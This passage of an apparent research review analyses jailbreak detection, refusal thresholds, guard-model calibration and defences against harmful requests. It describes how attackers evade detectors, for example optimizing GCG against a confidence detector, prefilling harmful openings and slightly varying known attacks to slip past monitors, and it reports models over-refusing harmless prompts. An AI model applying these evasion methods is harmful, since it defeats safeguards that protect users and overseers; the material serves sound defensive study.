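| Olmo 3 7B Think | 70.6% | 32.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 47.3% | 33.3% | 38.5% | 70.4% | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.5% | 21.3% | 44.9% | 49.2% | 0.76 | 0.82 |

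With the reminders, Phi-4 refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones, so the conclusion holds strongly there. Olmo refused far more of both but also separated them better. The other two models hardly changed. All the values are low, partly because most of the harmful prompts were disguised and most of the harmless ones looked suspicious.

Defenses that retrain the model were just as uneven. RAPO, which rewards safety reasoning suited to the risk of the request, raised d-prime from 0.43 to 0.78 on Qwen3 and from 0.26 to 0.93 on Olmo, but made it negative on Phi-4 and GPT-OSS. STAR-1, which trains on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, cut GPT-OSS's refusals of harmless prompts from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%.

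Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models to open with SafePath's sentence. On the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts fell from 50.8% to 0.8%, but the error rate on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 74.8%. On Qwen3 8B, the same training raised the XSTest error rate only from 1.6% to 9.2%. When they instead trained a single artificial token to start the distilled model's reasoning, its XSTest error rate was only 11.6%, but it still gave harmful answers to 23.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

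Safety defenses can also reduce the hesitation a monitor would use as a signal. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Ri and colleagues found fewer reversals after adding SafePath, PSR or SafeRemind, counting either all reversals or only those that changed the answer. The decline reached 95% on Phi-4. A monitor that relied on reversals would therefore need new thresholds after such a defense is added, and would have to ignore every "wait" the defense inserted.

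## Setting a threshold and what calibration leaves out

A signal becomes a refusal rule once an operator decides which of its values should trigger a refusal. AISA, for example, raises the scores of refusal words when its harm reading is high, so someone has to decide what counts as high. That decision depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that answering a request would be harmful, C_H the cost of harmful compliance and C_R the cost of a wrong refusal. Correct decisions cost nothing. Answering then costs p × C_H on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) × C_R. Refusing is cheaper when:

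p × C_H > (1 − p) × C_R

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_R / (C_R + C_H)

If one harmful answer is as bad as 99 wrong refusals, the system should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. If it is only as bad as nine wrong refusals, the threshold is 10%. A request to recite a novel and a request for a weapon therefore need different thresholds, even if the detector gives them the same score.

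The rule requires a probability of harm, so an operator can't apply it directly to an entropy of 1.2 bits or a compliance-refusal margin of 4. The operator can convert such a score into a probability by collecting labelled requests and finding what fraction of those with similar scores were harmful.

Refusing when harm is likely also differs from refusing when the system is uncertain. Binary entropy is 1 bit when the probability of harm is 50% but 0.08 bits when it is 99%, so a rule that refused only above 0.5 bits would refuse a request with a 50% chance of being harmful and answer one with a 99% chance.

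Uncertainty becomes more useful if the system can also send a request to a human reviewer. Suppose a harmful answer carries a loss of 100, a wrong refusal a loss of 1, and a review a loss of 0.5, and that review always gives the right result. Review then has the lowest expected loss when the chance of harm is between 0.5% and 50%. The system should answer below that range and refuse above it. Entropy is still a poor trigger for review. A request with a 2% chance of harm has an entropy of 0.14 bits and should go to review, while one with a 60% chance has an entropy of 0.97 bits and should be refused.

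### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged requests, or 1.9%, are harmful. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

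A system that refused every flagged request would refuse about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 53 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged requests to be harmful. By comparison, SENTRY's threshold is set to flag about a quarter of harmless prompts.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, includes the share of harmful content in a comparison of language models used as content moderators. The models judged about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. The cost per item is:

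R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful items that the model fails to flag, and λ is the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo 2 7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5 32B flagged more of the harmless items (18.6%) but missed far fewer of the harmful ones (8.7%).

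Hu finds that OLMo has the lowest expected loss when harmful content is rare. But the comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which has an expected loss of π × λ. If 1% of content is harmful (π = 0.01) and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm (λ = 10), the expected loss per item is 0.100 for flagging nothing, 0.151 for OLMo and 0.193 for Qwen. With these average rates, flagging nothing has a lower expected loss than OLMo whenever OLMo has a lower one than Qwen.

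### A second check

The example supports using a signal that takes little compute to choose which requests get a more careful check. Suppose a second check flags 90% of the harmful requests that reach it and 2% of the harmless ones. Of the 5,090 requests flagged by the first check, it would flag about 86 harmful and 100 harmless ones, so 46% of the final flags would be correct. If the first check uses 1 unit of compute per request and the second uses 100, running them in sequence uses an average of about 6 units per request, compared with 100 for running the second check on every request.

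This calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both react to strange wording, the second will often flag the same harmless requests that the first wrongly flagged. If it flagged 40% of those requests instead of 2%, only 4% of the final flags would be correct. The system also can't catch harmful requests that the first check misses, because they never reach the second. The first check's threshold should therefore be low enough to catch nearly all harmful requests, even if it also flags many harmless ones.

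Once a request has failed the checks, the system can do more than refuse:

| Response | If the request is harmless | If the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no help | The attacker gets no help but can try again |
| Ask a question | The user loses a little time | The attacker can lie |
| Answer in part | The user gets some of the help | The partial answer may still be useful for harm |
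| Send for review | The user has to wait | A reviewer can stop the answer |

For the librarian's request, the system could ask which book it is and then look up whether the copyright has expired. It could also offer a summary of the chapter. Asking a question is less useful when the system can't check the answer, for example when it asks whether the user is a librarian. Review suits posts on a social network better than a live conversation, because few users will wait an hour for a reply.

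How much review helps depends on whether the model is less confident when it makes mistakes. When Hu simulated sending the least confident half of the items to reviewers, the error rate on the other half was 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 17.3% on all items. For OLMo, the error rate on the other half was still 24.7%. Few operators could afford to review half of all content.

A reviewer can't always settle a case either. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which trains a model to decide when moderation cases should go to people, distinguishes "Tough Calls" from "Policy Gaps". A tough call goes to a senior reviewer, but a policy gap requires changing the policy or retraining the model.

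### Refusal tokens

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on example answers that began with a special token, "refuse" for refusals and "respond" for all others. The model learned to produce one of these tokens first. For each request, a program reads the probability of the refuse token and inserts that token if the probability exceeds a threshold T. Lowering T produces more refusals without retraining.

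Unlike ordinary first-token confidence, this probability reflects only the decision to refuse or help, not the choice of opening words.

The test used CoCoNot, a dataset with 1,000 requests that a model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Safety is one of its five reasons for refusing, and others include missing information and tasks that the model can't perform. Training with the tokens raised the F1 score from 0.918 to 0.940, even without a threshold, and lowered wrong refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%. Refusals of unsafe requests rose only from 99.2% to 99.5%, so nearly all the improvement came from other kinds of request.

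Setting T to 0.1 made the model refuse every unsafe request, but wrong refusals rose to 22.8%. A version with a separate refuse token for each category gave finer control. Applying the same threshold to two of the non-safety categories raised that version's F1 score from 0.935 to 0.946, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. But Jain and colleagues chose those thresholds using the test questions, so the result would probably be worse on new questions.

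The token's probability was an inaccurate forecast of refusal. When Jain and colleagues compared it with how often the model refused, its calibration error was 0.27, or 0.23 after a standard correction. The model also refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had produced the respond token.

They did not test jailbreaks and assumed that users were not malicious. They acknowledge that an attacker could search for a prompt that affects the token directly, much as GCG searches for prompts that make "Sure, here is" likely. Later work has also used trained tokens to influence refusal. For example, *First Token Matters* added an artificial token to a reasoning model in 2026, but the model still answered many jailbreaks harmfully.

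### What a calibrated score measures

Calibration research usually studies questions with a known answer. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, lets an operator set an error budget, such as errors on at most 5% of the questions the model answers. A person can check whether a date or a sum is right, so it is clear what counts as an error.

Whether a refusal is right depends on the policy, and people disagree about policies. One company may allow a model to recite a page of a recent novel, while another forbids even a paragraph. For the same model and request, a score of 80% can be well calibrated under the first company's labels and badly calibrated under the second's. Gondil's calibration figures avoid this problem only because they measure whether a model correctly predicted its refusal, not whether the refusal was justified.

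The problem also affects the data in Hu's benchmark, which keeps the labels of its seven sources even though they define harm differently. Two language models relabelled a sample using the sources' own policies and agreed closely with the original labels. This is evidence that the labels follow those policies, but it can't show that the policies are right.

Average calibration error can also hide failures on the rare requests that matter most. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that gives every request a 0.1% chance of harm has a calibration error of zero and can't identify a single attack. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking, at 0.127, although it missed more than half of the harmful items. Separating the two kinds of item reveals the problem:

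| Model | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

Llama flagged 85% of harmless items, so its confidence was nearly always justified on harmful items and badly misplaced on harmless ones.

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant T chosen on labelled data. If z is the score for "harmful" minus the score for "harmless", then:

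p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

Hu fitted T on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which means all the models were overconfident. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no decisions, because a model flags an item when p exceeds 50%, and the correction leaves z on the same side of zero.

With a cost threshold, however, temperature scaling can change decisions. If z is −6, p is 0.2%, so a system with a 1% threshold will answer. If T is 3, p becomes 12%, and the system will refuse. But scaling never changes how requests rank, so it can't help a detector distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones.

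Calibration also depends on the share of harmful requests in the data. Suppose a score of 90% is accurate on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful. Among requests with that score, harmful ones outnumber harmless ones by nine to one. If ordinary use has one harmful request for every 999 harmless ones, those odds fall to 9 to 999, and a request with the same score has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. An operator who still treated the score as a 90% chance of harm would refuse far too often.

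### Calibration of guard models

The second check is often a guard model, a safety classifier such as Llama Guard. Its confidence applies to the text it reads and doesn't measure whether another model was unsure about complying.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average calibration errors were 14.4% on requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% on answers (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, which their accuracy did not justify.

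Jailbreaks made the confidence of these models less reliable. On a set of requests rewritten by attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. If both figures are correct, most of that error came from underconfidence, meaning that WildGuard was right more often than its confidence suggested. An F1 score of 92.8% allows at most 13.4% of verdicts to be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 21.5 points must come from underconfidence. Sending WildGuard's low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would then mostly give them attacks that it had already classified correctly.

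Liu and colleagues tried two corrections that take little compute. They fitted temperature scaling on XSTest and applied the fitted temperature to the other benchmarks. They also tried contextual calibration, which measures a model's bias on a blank input and corrects for it.

| Guard model | Text judged | Original ECE | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Requests | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
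| Llama Guard 3 | Requests | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard | Requests | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| MD-Judge | Answers | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

These gains are far smaller than Hu's, and some of the corrections made calibration much worse. The two studies used different models and different data. Hu fitted and tested the temperature on the same mixture of benchmarks, while Liu and colleagues fitted it on one benchmark and applied it to others. A correction that works on familiar requests may therefore do little for new ones, and jailbreaks are designed to be unlike the requests that a system handles well.

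In another test, they replaced the answers to safe and unsafe requests with a blank space and had Llama Guard 3 judge the blank answers. It gave them an average 62.9% chance of being safe after a safe request, but only 16.4% after an unsafe one. A guard model used as a second check on answers may therefore partly repeat a judgment about the request, including any mistakes in it.

Guard models may still be better calibrated than general-purpose models doing the same job. Hu compared the two on six benchmarks, leaving out those that overlapped with the guard models' training data. Four guard models had an average calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of the items it missed fall outside its policy.

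Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed what the guard model predicts. Most guard models read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". Their model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and tries to reconstruct them, once under the assumption that the text is unsafe and once under the assumption that it is safe. The score compares the results:

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

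A positive score means the unsafe label explains the text better. LLaDA-Guard had an average calibration error of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Its average F1 score was slightly higher than any other tested guard model's. It also correctly passed 87.9% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito, while the largest Qwen3Guard passed 80.2% and WildGuard passed 77.0%.

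Lek and colleagues also counted wrong verdicts that a model gave with more than 90% confidence, because these do the most damage in use. LLaDA-Guard gave relatively few. This count is more useful to an operator than average calibration error, since a review triggered by low confidence would miss these mistakes.

LLaDA-Guard converts its score into a probability by assuming that half of all texts are unsafe. If only 1 in 1,000 texts is unsafe, the operator should subtract the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.9, from the score before converting it. This step is still needed when the model is well calibrated on a benchmark.

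### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators, offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being accurate. Suppose an operator has harm scores for 99 past attacks and wants to catch 95% of future ones. The operator sets the threshold at the 95th highest score, so the system flags 95 of the 99. A new attack gets through only if its score is among the lowest five of all 100, which has a 5% chance if the new attack is equally likely to have any rank.

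That last condition follows from exchangeability, the assumption that the past and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated and the detector is poor.

The guarantee can also be useless, because a system that refuses everything catches at least 95% of attacks. With fewer than 19 past attacks, refusing everything is the only way to guarantee 95%, because even flagging all of them is not enough evidence. The guarantee is also an average over attacks, so a system could catch every common attack and miss every example of a rare kind that makes up 5% of the total. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes proofs that no method can guarantee the same rate for every kind of case without assumptions about the data.

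It also matters which rate the guarantee limits. *CORA* (2026) uses a version of the method for agents that operate a phone, and guarantees that on average no more than, say, 1% of the actions the agent carries out on its own will be harmful. If only 1 proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, an agent that carries out everything meets that target. An operator worried about attacks needs a guarantee that applies specifically to attacks.

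In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) use past attacks to set a threshold for stopping attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Their system updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation if the score crosses the threshold. The score combines a guard model's verdict with a measure of how different the text is from ordinary conversations.

The guarantee held when the test attacks came from the same source as the calibration attacks. With the false refusal rate held at 5%, between 3.4% and 12.5% of the attacks written by a language model succeeded, compared with 19.8% and 47.2% in two sets based on attacks written by people. Catching more of the attacks in those two sets would have meant ending more harmless conversations.

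An attacker has good reason to break the exchangeability assumption. An attacker whose method is blocked will try another, so future attacks will differ from past ones because of the defense. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others, the guarantee held in most cases but sometimes failed. The test probably understates the danger, because these three strategies were already public and nobody had designed them to defeat this system. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports another failure, in which social pressure on a language model shifts its scores away from those used for calibration.

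One response is to watch for attacks that don't resemble the known ones. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare the hidden state for each incoming prompt with those for prompts from every known attack method. For each method, they compute the share of past prompts that were at least as unusual as the new one. If the last ten prompts fit none of the known methods, and this holds for three steps in a row, the system sends every later prompt to stricter review.

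Adding this monitor to two existing defenses on Llama 2 7B raised the share of successful attacks they intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1% and from 30.4% to 37.4%. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole history added about 10 percentage points to each. These figures assume that the stricter review always stops the harmful answer. The experiment also used only streams of attack prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a new but harmless use of the model would trigger the monitor.

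The monitor most often missed new methods that resembled a known one. Across 11 attack methods, the rate at which it flagged a method as new had a 0.98 correlation with the method's distance from the nearest known one. An attacker could therefore avoid this alarm by changing a known method only slightly, although the existing defense may then be more likely to catch the attack.

### Better judgment or more refusals

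Any of these rules can reduce successful attacks simply by making the model refuse more often. To distinguish this from better judgment, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, asked a model whether it would refuse each request and recorded the probability of "refuse" with and without a defense. They call the effect a safety shift if the average probability rises for harmful and harmless requests alike, and harmfulness discrimination if the probabilities for the two groups move further apart.

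Suppose a defense raises the average probability of refusal for harmful requests from 40% to 60%. If the average for harmless requests also rises, from 10% to 30%, the defense has mainly made the model more cautious. If the average for harmless requests instead falls from 10% to 5%, the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

They tested 28 defenses, mostly on LLaVA 1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. Safety reminders and additional safety training mainly made models more likely to refuse requests in general, whether harmful or harmless. Rewriting the request, for instance by adding a description of the image or an analysis of the user's intention, mainly made models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

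The model's actual answers support this division less clearly. The table shows results on MOSSBench, whose harmless requests look suspicious. The d-prime values are calculated from the published rates.

| Defense | Harmful requests blocked (7B) | Harmless requests not answered (7B) | d-prime (7B) | d-prime (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 3% | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| Reminder with examples | 37% | 5% | 1.31 | 1.46 |
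| Safety training | 50% | 12% | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Image description added | 21% | 2% | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Intention analysis | 20% | 1% | 1.48 | 1.24 |

The reminder improved discrimination on the smaller model about as much as adding an image description did. On the larger model, the reminder gave the best discrimination in the table, while the image description made discrimination worse. Some of these differences are uncertain because d-prime is sensitive to rounding when a rate is 1% or 2%. Still, a model's predictions about whether it would refuse are an imperfect guide to how a defense will affect its answers.

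Long and colleagues also found that combining a method of each type usually gave a better balance than combining two that both make the model more cautious. The corresponding test for an uncertainty-based rule is to compare it with a simpler way of refusing more, such as lowering the refusal token's threshold, at the same rate of wrong refusals. If the uncertainty signal doesn't stop more harmful answers at that rate, it has no advantage over lowering the threshold. Park and colleagues' early-stop rule has not been compared this way.

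## Attacks that leave the model confident

An uncertainty threshold can stop an answer only if the model's uncertainty rises, and that rise is often unlikely. Once an answer has begun compliantly, the words already written make the next ones easy to predict. Step 1 of a set of instructions makes step 2 more predictable, as the first sentence of a memorized chapter does for the second. Uncertainty may therefore be lowest where a refusal is most needed. Confident continuation is harmful compliance with high token probabilities and no sign of hesitation.

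Vicuna 13B probably complied with some jailbreaks confidently. When Rubenbauer and colleagues attacked it, their keyword search classified 96% of its answers to jailbreaks as compliant. A quarter of its answers to jailbreaks scored 0.03 or less for uncertainty, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 97% per token. Three quarters of its answers to harmless requests scored 0.14 or more. Vicuna has no standard refusal phrase, so the search may have missed some refusals, but probably not all of these very confident answers were refusals.

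A detector has to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, so a harmful answer can escape it by being as predictable as an ordinary answer. Its entropy doesn't have to be low in absolute terms. Shen and colleagues found that harmful answers had higher entropy than refusals on all four of their models, which is compatible with this objection.

### Safety training that reaches only the first words

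Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the problem to safety training. They sent 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the base version, which has no safety training, to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few words.

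To see whether developers' training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions' predictions at each token of a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σᵥ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability that the base model gives to it. Suppose the only possible tokens are one that refuses and one that complies. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If the two models agree, it is 0. In Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than deep into it, where the trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

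Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people who write example answers for training don't start giving harmful help and then refuse. Second, reward-based training uses the model's own answers, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, the model is rarely penalized for what it would write after a compliant opening.

Such training can make a harmful answer very unlikely without making its later words unlikely. If a model begins to comply 0.1% of the time and goes on to help in 90% of those cases, the chance of harmful help is 0.09%. If someone supplies the opening, the chance is 90%. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40.

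The closest evidence about confidence is another measurement in the same paper, of the chat model's surprisal at each token of 100 harmful answers. Surprisal was much higher at the first few positions than later, so the resistance appears mainly in tokens that an attacker can supply. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 2% and each of the next nine tokens 90%, the average surprisal is 0.49 nats over all ten tokens but only 0.11 over the last nine. A detector that scores only the model's own tokens gets the lower figure when an attacker supplies "Sure".

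This evidence is indirect because the model did not write those 100 answers and might be more or less sure of its own wording. A small KL divergence shows only that safety training hardly changed the predictions, and the base model may have been unsure of the next word.

Later models had the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that starting an answer with 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

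### Competition inside the network

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce this behavior. They studied an attack that makes a harmful request look as if its answer has already begun, and paired each request with a version that the model usually refused. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one version to the other, and for most heads this had little effect on the next-token probabilities.

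They then switched off the ten most influential heads in Llama 2 7B one by one. The attack succeeded more often without some of them, which they call safety heads, and less often without others, which they call continuation heads. Strengthening the heads had the opposite effects. The table shows the attack's success rate on three sets of harmful requests when they multiplied the output of three heads of one type by five.

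| Requests | Unchanged | Safety heads strengthened | Continuation heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the safety heads mainly recognize harm in Llama and mainly produce refusals in Qwen2.5 7B. With these heads switched off, Llama recognized 51.5% of harmful requests as harmful when asked, compared with 89.0% normally. Qwen still recognized 97.1% with its corresponding heads switched off.

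A model can be confident even when its safety heads and continuation heads compete. Suppose the safety heads add 6 to the score of a refusing token, the continuation heads add 12 to the score of a compliant one, and no other token is likely. The gap is 6, so the model gives the compliant token a probability of 99.8%. Without the safety heads, the probability would be over 99.99%, so entropy is close to zero in both cases. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 3 makes the difference easier to see, because the probabilities become 88% with the safety heads and 98% without them. But a detector still can't determine from those probabilities whether the competing token was a refusal or another way to comply.

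Deng and colleagues used the competition to build a defense that needs no measure of uncertainty. At each step, they run the model unchanged, with stronger safety heads and with stronger continuation heads, and combine the scores:

z = z(unchanged) + α × [z(safety) − z(continuation)]

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. On Qwen, the correction cut the attack's success rate from 36% to 9% on JailbreakBench and from 68% to 7% on MaliciousInstruct. The same procedure with randomly chosen heads gave 30% and 67%, so the choice of heads matters. Running the model three times takes a lot of compute, so a copy was also trained to imitate the corrected scores in a single run. The attack succeeded against the copy 8% and 5% of the time, and the copy showed almost no loss on general tests.

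The experiments covered two 7-billion-parameter models, one attack, and answers of at most 32 tokens, so it is unclear whether the same heads matter under other attacks or later in a long answer. The general tests measured knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, but not how often the models refused harmless requests.

### What each signal could catch

Some attacks leave the conflict between harm and compliance measurable, as Kwon's attack on the beginning of the answer did. A probe on the request could catch such an attack even if the model were nearly certain of every token in its answer.

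Other attacks remove the conflict by hiding the harm. When Luo and colleagues encoded harmful and harmless requests, their harm score barely separated the two. The best chance of detection then comes once the answer contains readable harmful text. Zhang and colleagues found that hidden states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the answer but became easier to separate as the answer grew, if the researchers read the states in the right place.

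A third kind of attack is tuned to avoid triggering a particular signal. The last column of the table gives the change that would do this.

| Signal | If the conflict remains | If the attack hides the harm | What would silence the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and first-token confidence | Useful if refusal keeps a fair share of the probability | Reacts at most to odd wording | A more predictable opening |
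| Compliance-refusal margin | May show that refusal is late or missing | Resembles that of a harmless answer | Higher scores for compliance words |
| Disagreement between samples | Useful if some samples refuse | Disappears if every sample complies | More reliable compliance |
| Forecast of refusal | Useful if the model forecasts refusal and then complies | Forecast and answer agree | A prompt that also misleads the forecast |
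| Harm probe on the request | Useful even if the answer is confident | Low reading | A change in the network's representation of the request |
| Concerns in written reasoning | Useful if the model states them | Few concerns to state | Control over the reasoning as well as the answer |
| Check of the answer's text | Useful once the harm is on the page | Useful if the answer is readable | Disguised harmful text in the answer |

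Improving an attack can suppress the first three signals with no extra effort, because the attacker already wants a more predictable opening, higher scores for compliance words and more reliable compliance. Suppressing the other four requires a further change, and disguising the answer may also make it less useful to the attacker.

Checking the text can also miss some attacks. The librarian's chapter may contain nothing dangerous, so a classifier trained to recognize instructions for weapons or fraud would pass it. To catch it, the system would have to compare the answer with the protected book.

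Jailbreaks written by hand, without an automated search, can also leave a model confident. Chen and colleagues tested 28 of them, treating low first-token confidence as a sign of attack. On Vicuna 7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.431 for jailbreaks that set competing objectives against each other and 0.563 for those that rely on unfamiliar forms, both close to guessing. On Llama 2 7B, the same method detected the same prompts well, with AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.923.

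### Tests against an attacker who knows the detector

A detector's results on existing jailbreaks may not hold once attackers know how it works. Only some studies of the main signals tested this.

| Detector | Signal | Treatment of an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FJD (Chen and colleagues) | First-token confidence | Tested: AUROC fell to 0.476 |
| Gradient Cuff | Refusal rate and its sensitivity to noise | Tested: refusals of PAIR attacks fell from 69.4% to 35.6% |
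| Sentinel | Harm probes at several layers | Tested: the search evaded it in up to 58% of cases |
| SENTRY (Rubenbauer and colleagues) | Surprisal of the first ten tokens | Assumes attackers won't optimize against it |
| Entropy trend (Nikolenko and colleagues) | Change in entropy across the prompt | Left to future work |
| Early-stop rule (Park and colleagues) | Compliance-refusal margin | Manipulating the scores is outside the threat model |

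For their test, Chen and colleagues ran GCG's search with FJD in place, so that the search looked for a string that worked under the conditions in which the detector measures confidence. On Vicuna 7B, FJD's AUROC fell from 0.725 against ordinary GCG attacks to 0.476, slightly worse than guessing.

FJD is easy to attack because GCG already tends to raise first-token confidence when it searches for a compliant opening. The sentence FJD adds interferes with this when the attacker doesn't know about it, but much of that protection disappears once the attacker includes the sentence in the search.

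FJD did much better when the attacker had to develop the attack on another model. When Chen and colleagues developed attacks on Llama 2 and Guanaco and used them on Vicuna, FJD detected them with AUROCs of 0.902 and 0.889. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detection method secret, and these results support limiting access to the model as well. But AUROC doesn't measure how many of the transferred prompts obtained harmful answers. A prompt that no longer works well may be easy to detect because it fails to produce a confident, compliant opening.

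Internal monitors offer no safe alternative by themselves, since attackers who optimize against them have evaded them too.

SENTRY may be vulnerable for the same reason as FJD. Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who understand the method could write prompts that reduce uncertainty. They tested a fixed wrapper full of strange insertions, which is almost the opposite of an attack designed to produce predictable text. SENTRY's score covers ten tokens instead of one, which makes such an attack somewhat harder, but GCG already makes a phrase of several tokens likely, so an attacker could extend that phrase.

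The entropy trend may also be easy to evade. It failed on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so an attacker might change the trend by rewording a request without hiding the harm. Nikolenko and colleagues list such attacks as future experiments.

### Using several signals at once

Rubenbauer and colleagues and Nikolenko and colleagues both suggest combining their signals with others. An attack that evades each of two detectors 30% of the time evades both only 9% of the time if the detectors fail independently, but still 30% of the time if they fail on the same prompts. Combining detectors also raises the false alarm rate. Two independent detectors that each flag 5% of harmless requests together flag 9.75%.

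In Sentinel, the full detector was harder to evade than a probe at a single layer, which is some evidence that combining readings makes attacks more difficult. But the detector's readings all come from probes trained on the same data, so this doesn't show how well different kinds of signal would work together.

Adding a second signal may help little if it is closely related to the first. Park and colleagues compared the compliance-refusal margin with a hidden-state reading of refusal over the first five steps of the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute correlation was at least 0.70 for all three attacks, so an attacker who changed one signal would probably change the other too. On Qwen2.5 7B, the average correlation was about zero. Park and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their fixed word lists, so it may mean that one of the signals doesn't work on Qwen, not that the pair is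 harder to fool.

SENTRY and Park and colleagues' rule would make a more promising pair. SENTRY flags answers that are too uncertain, while the rule halts answers in which the margin between refusal and compliance never favors refusal. An attacker who makes compliance more predictable to evade SENTRY therefore becomes more likely to trigger the rule. Averaged over the whole answer, the margin favored compliance in 263 of 285 successful attacks (92.3%).

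Nearly every good answer to a harmless question is also confident and shows no sign of refusal. The same is true of the responses to many failed attacks. The average margin favored compliance in 216 of the 435 failures (49.7%), and only 55% of the attacks with such a margin had succeeded. The system therefore needs some evidence of harm as well as a lack of hesitation.

### Training a model to recover

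A developer can also try to remove the weakness behind confident continuation. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on 256 examples that each combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came directly after the request, and the rest of the time it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the model had to break off and refuse. The researchers mixed in ordinary requests, with the original model's answers, to preserve its usefulness.

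| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

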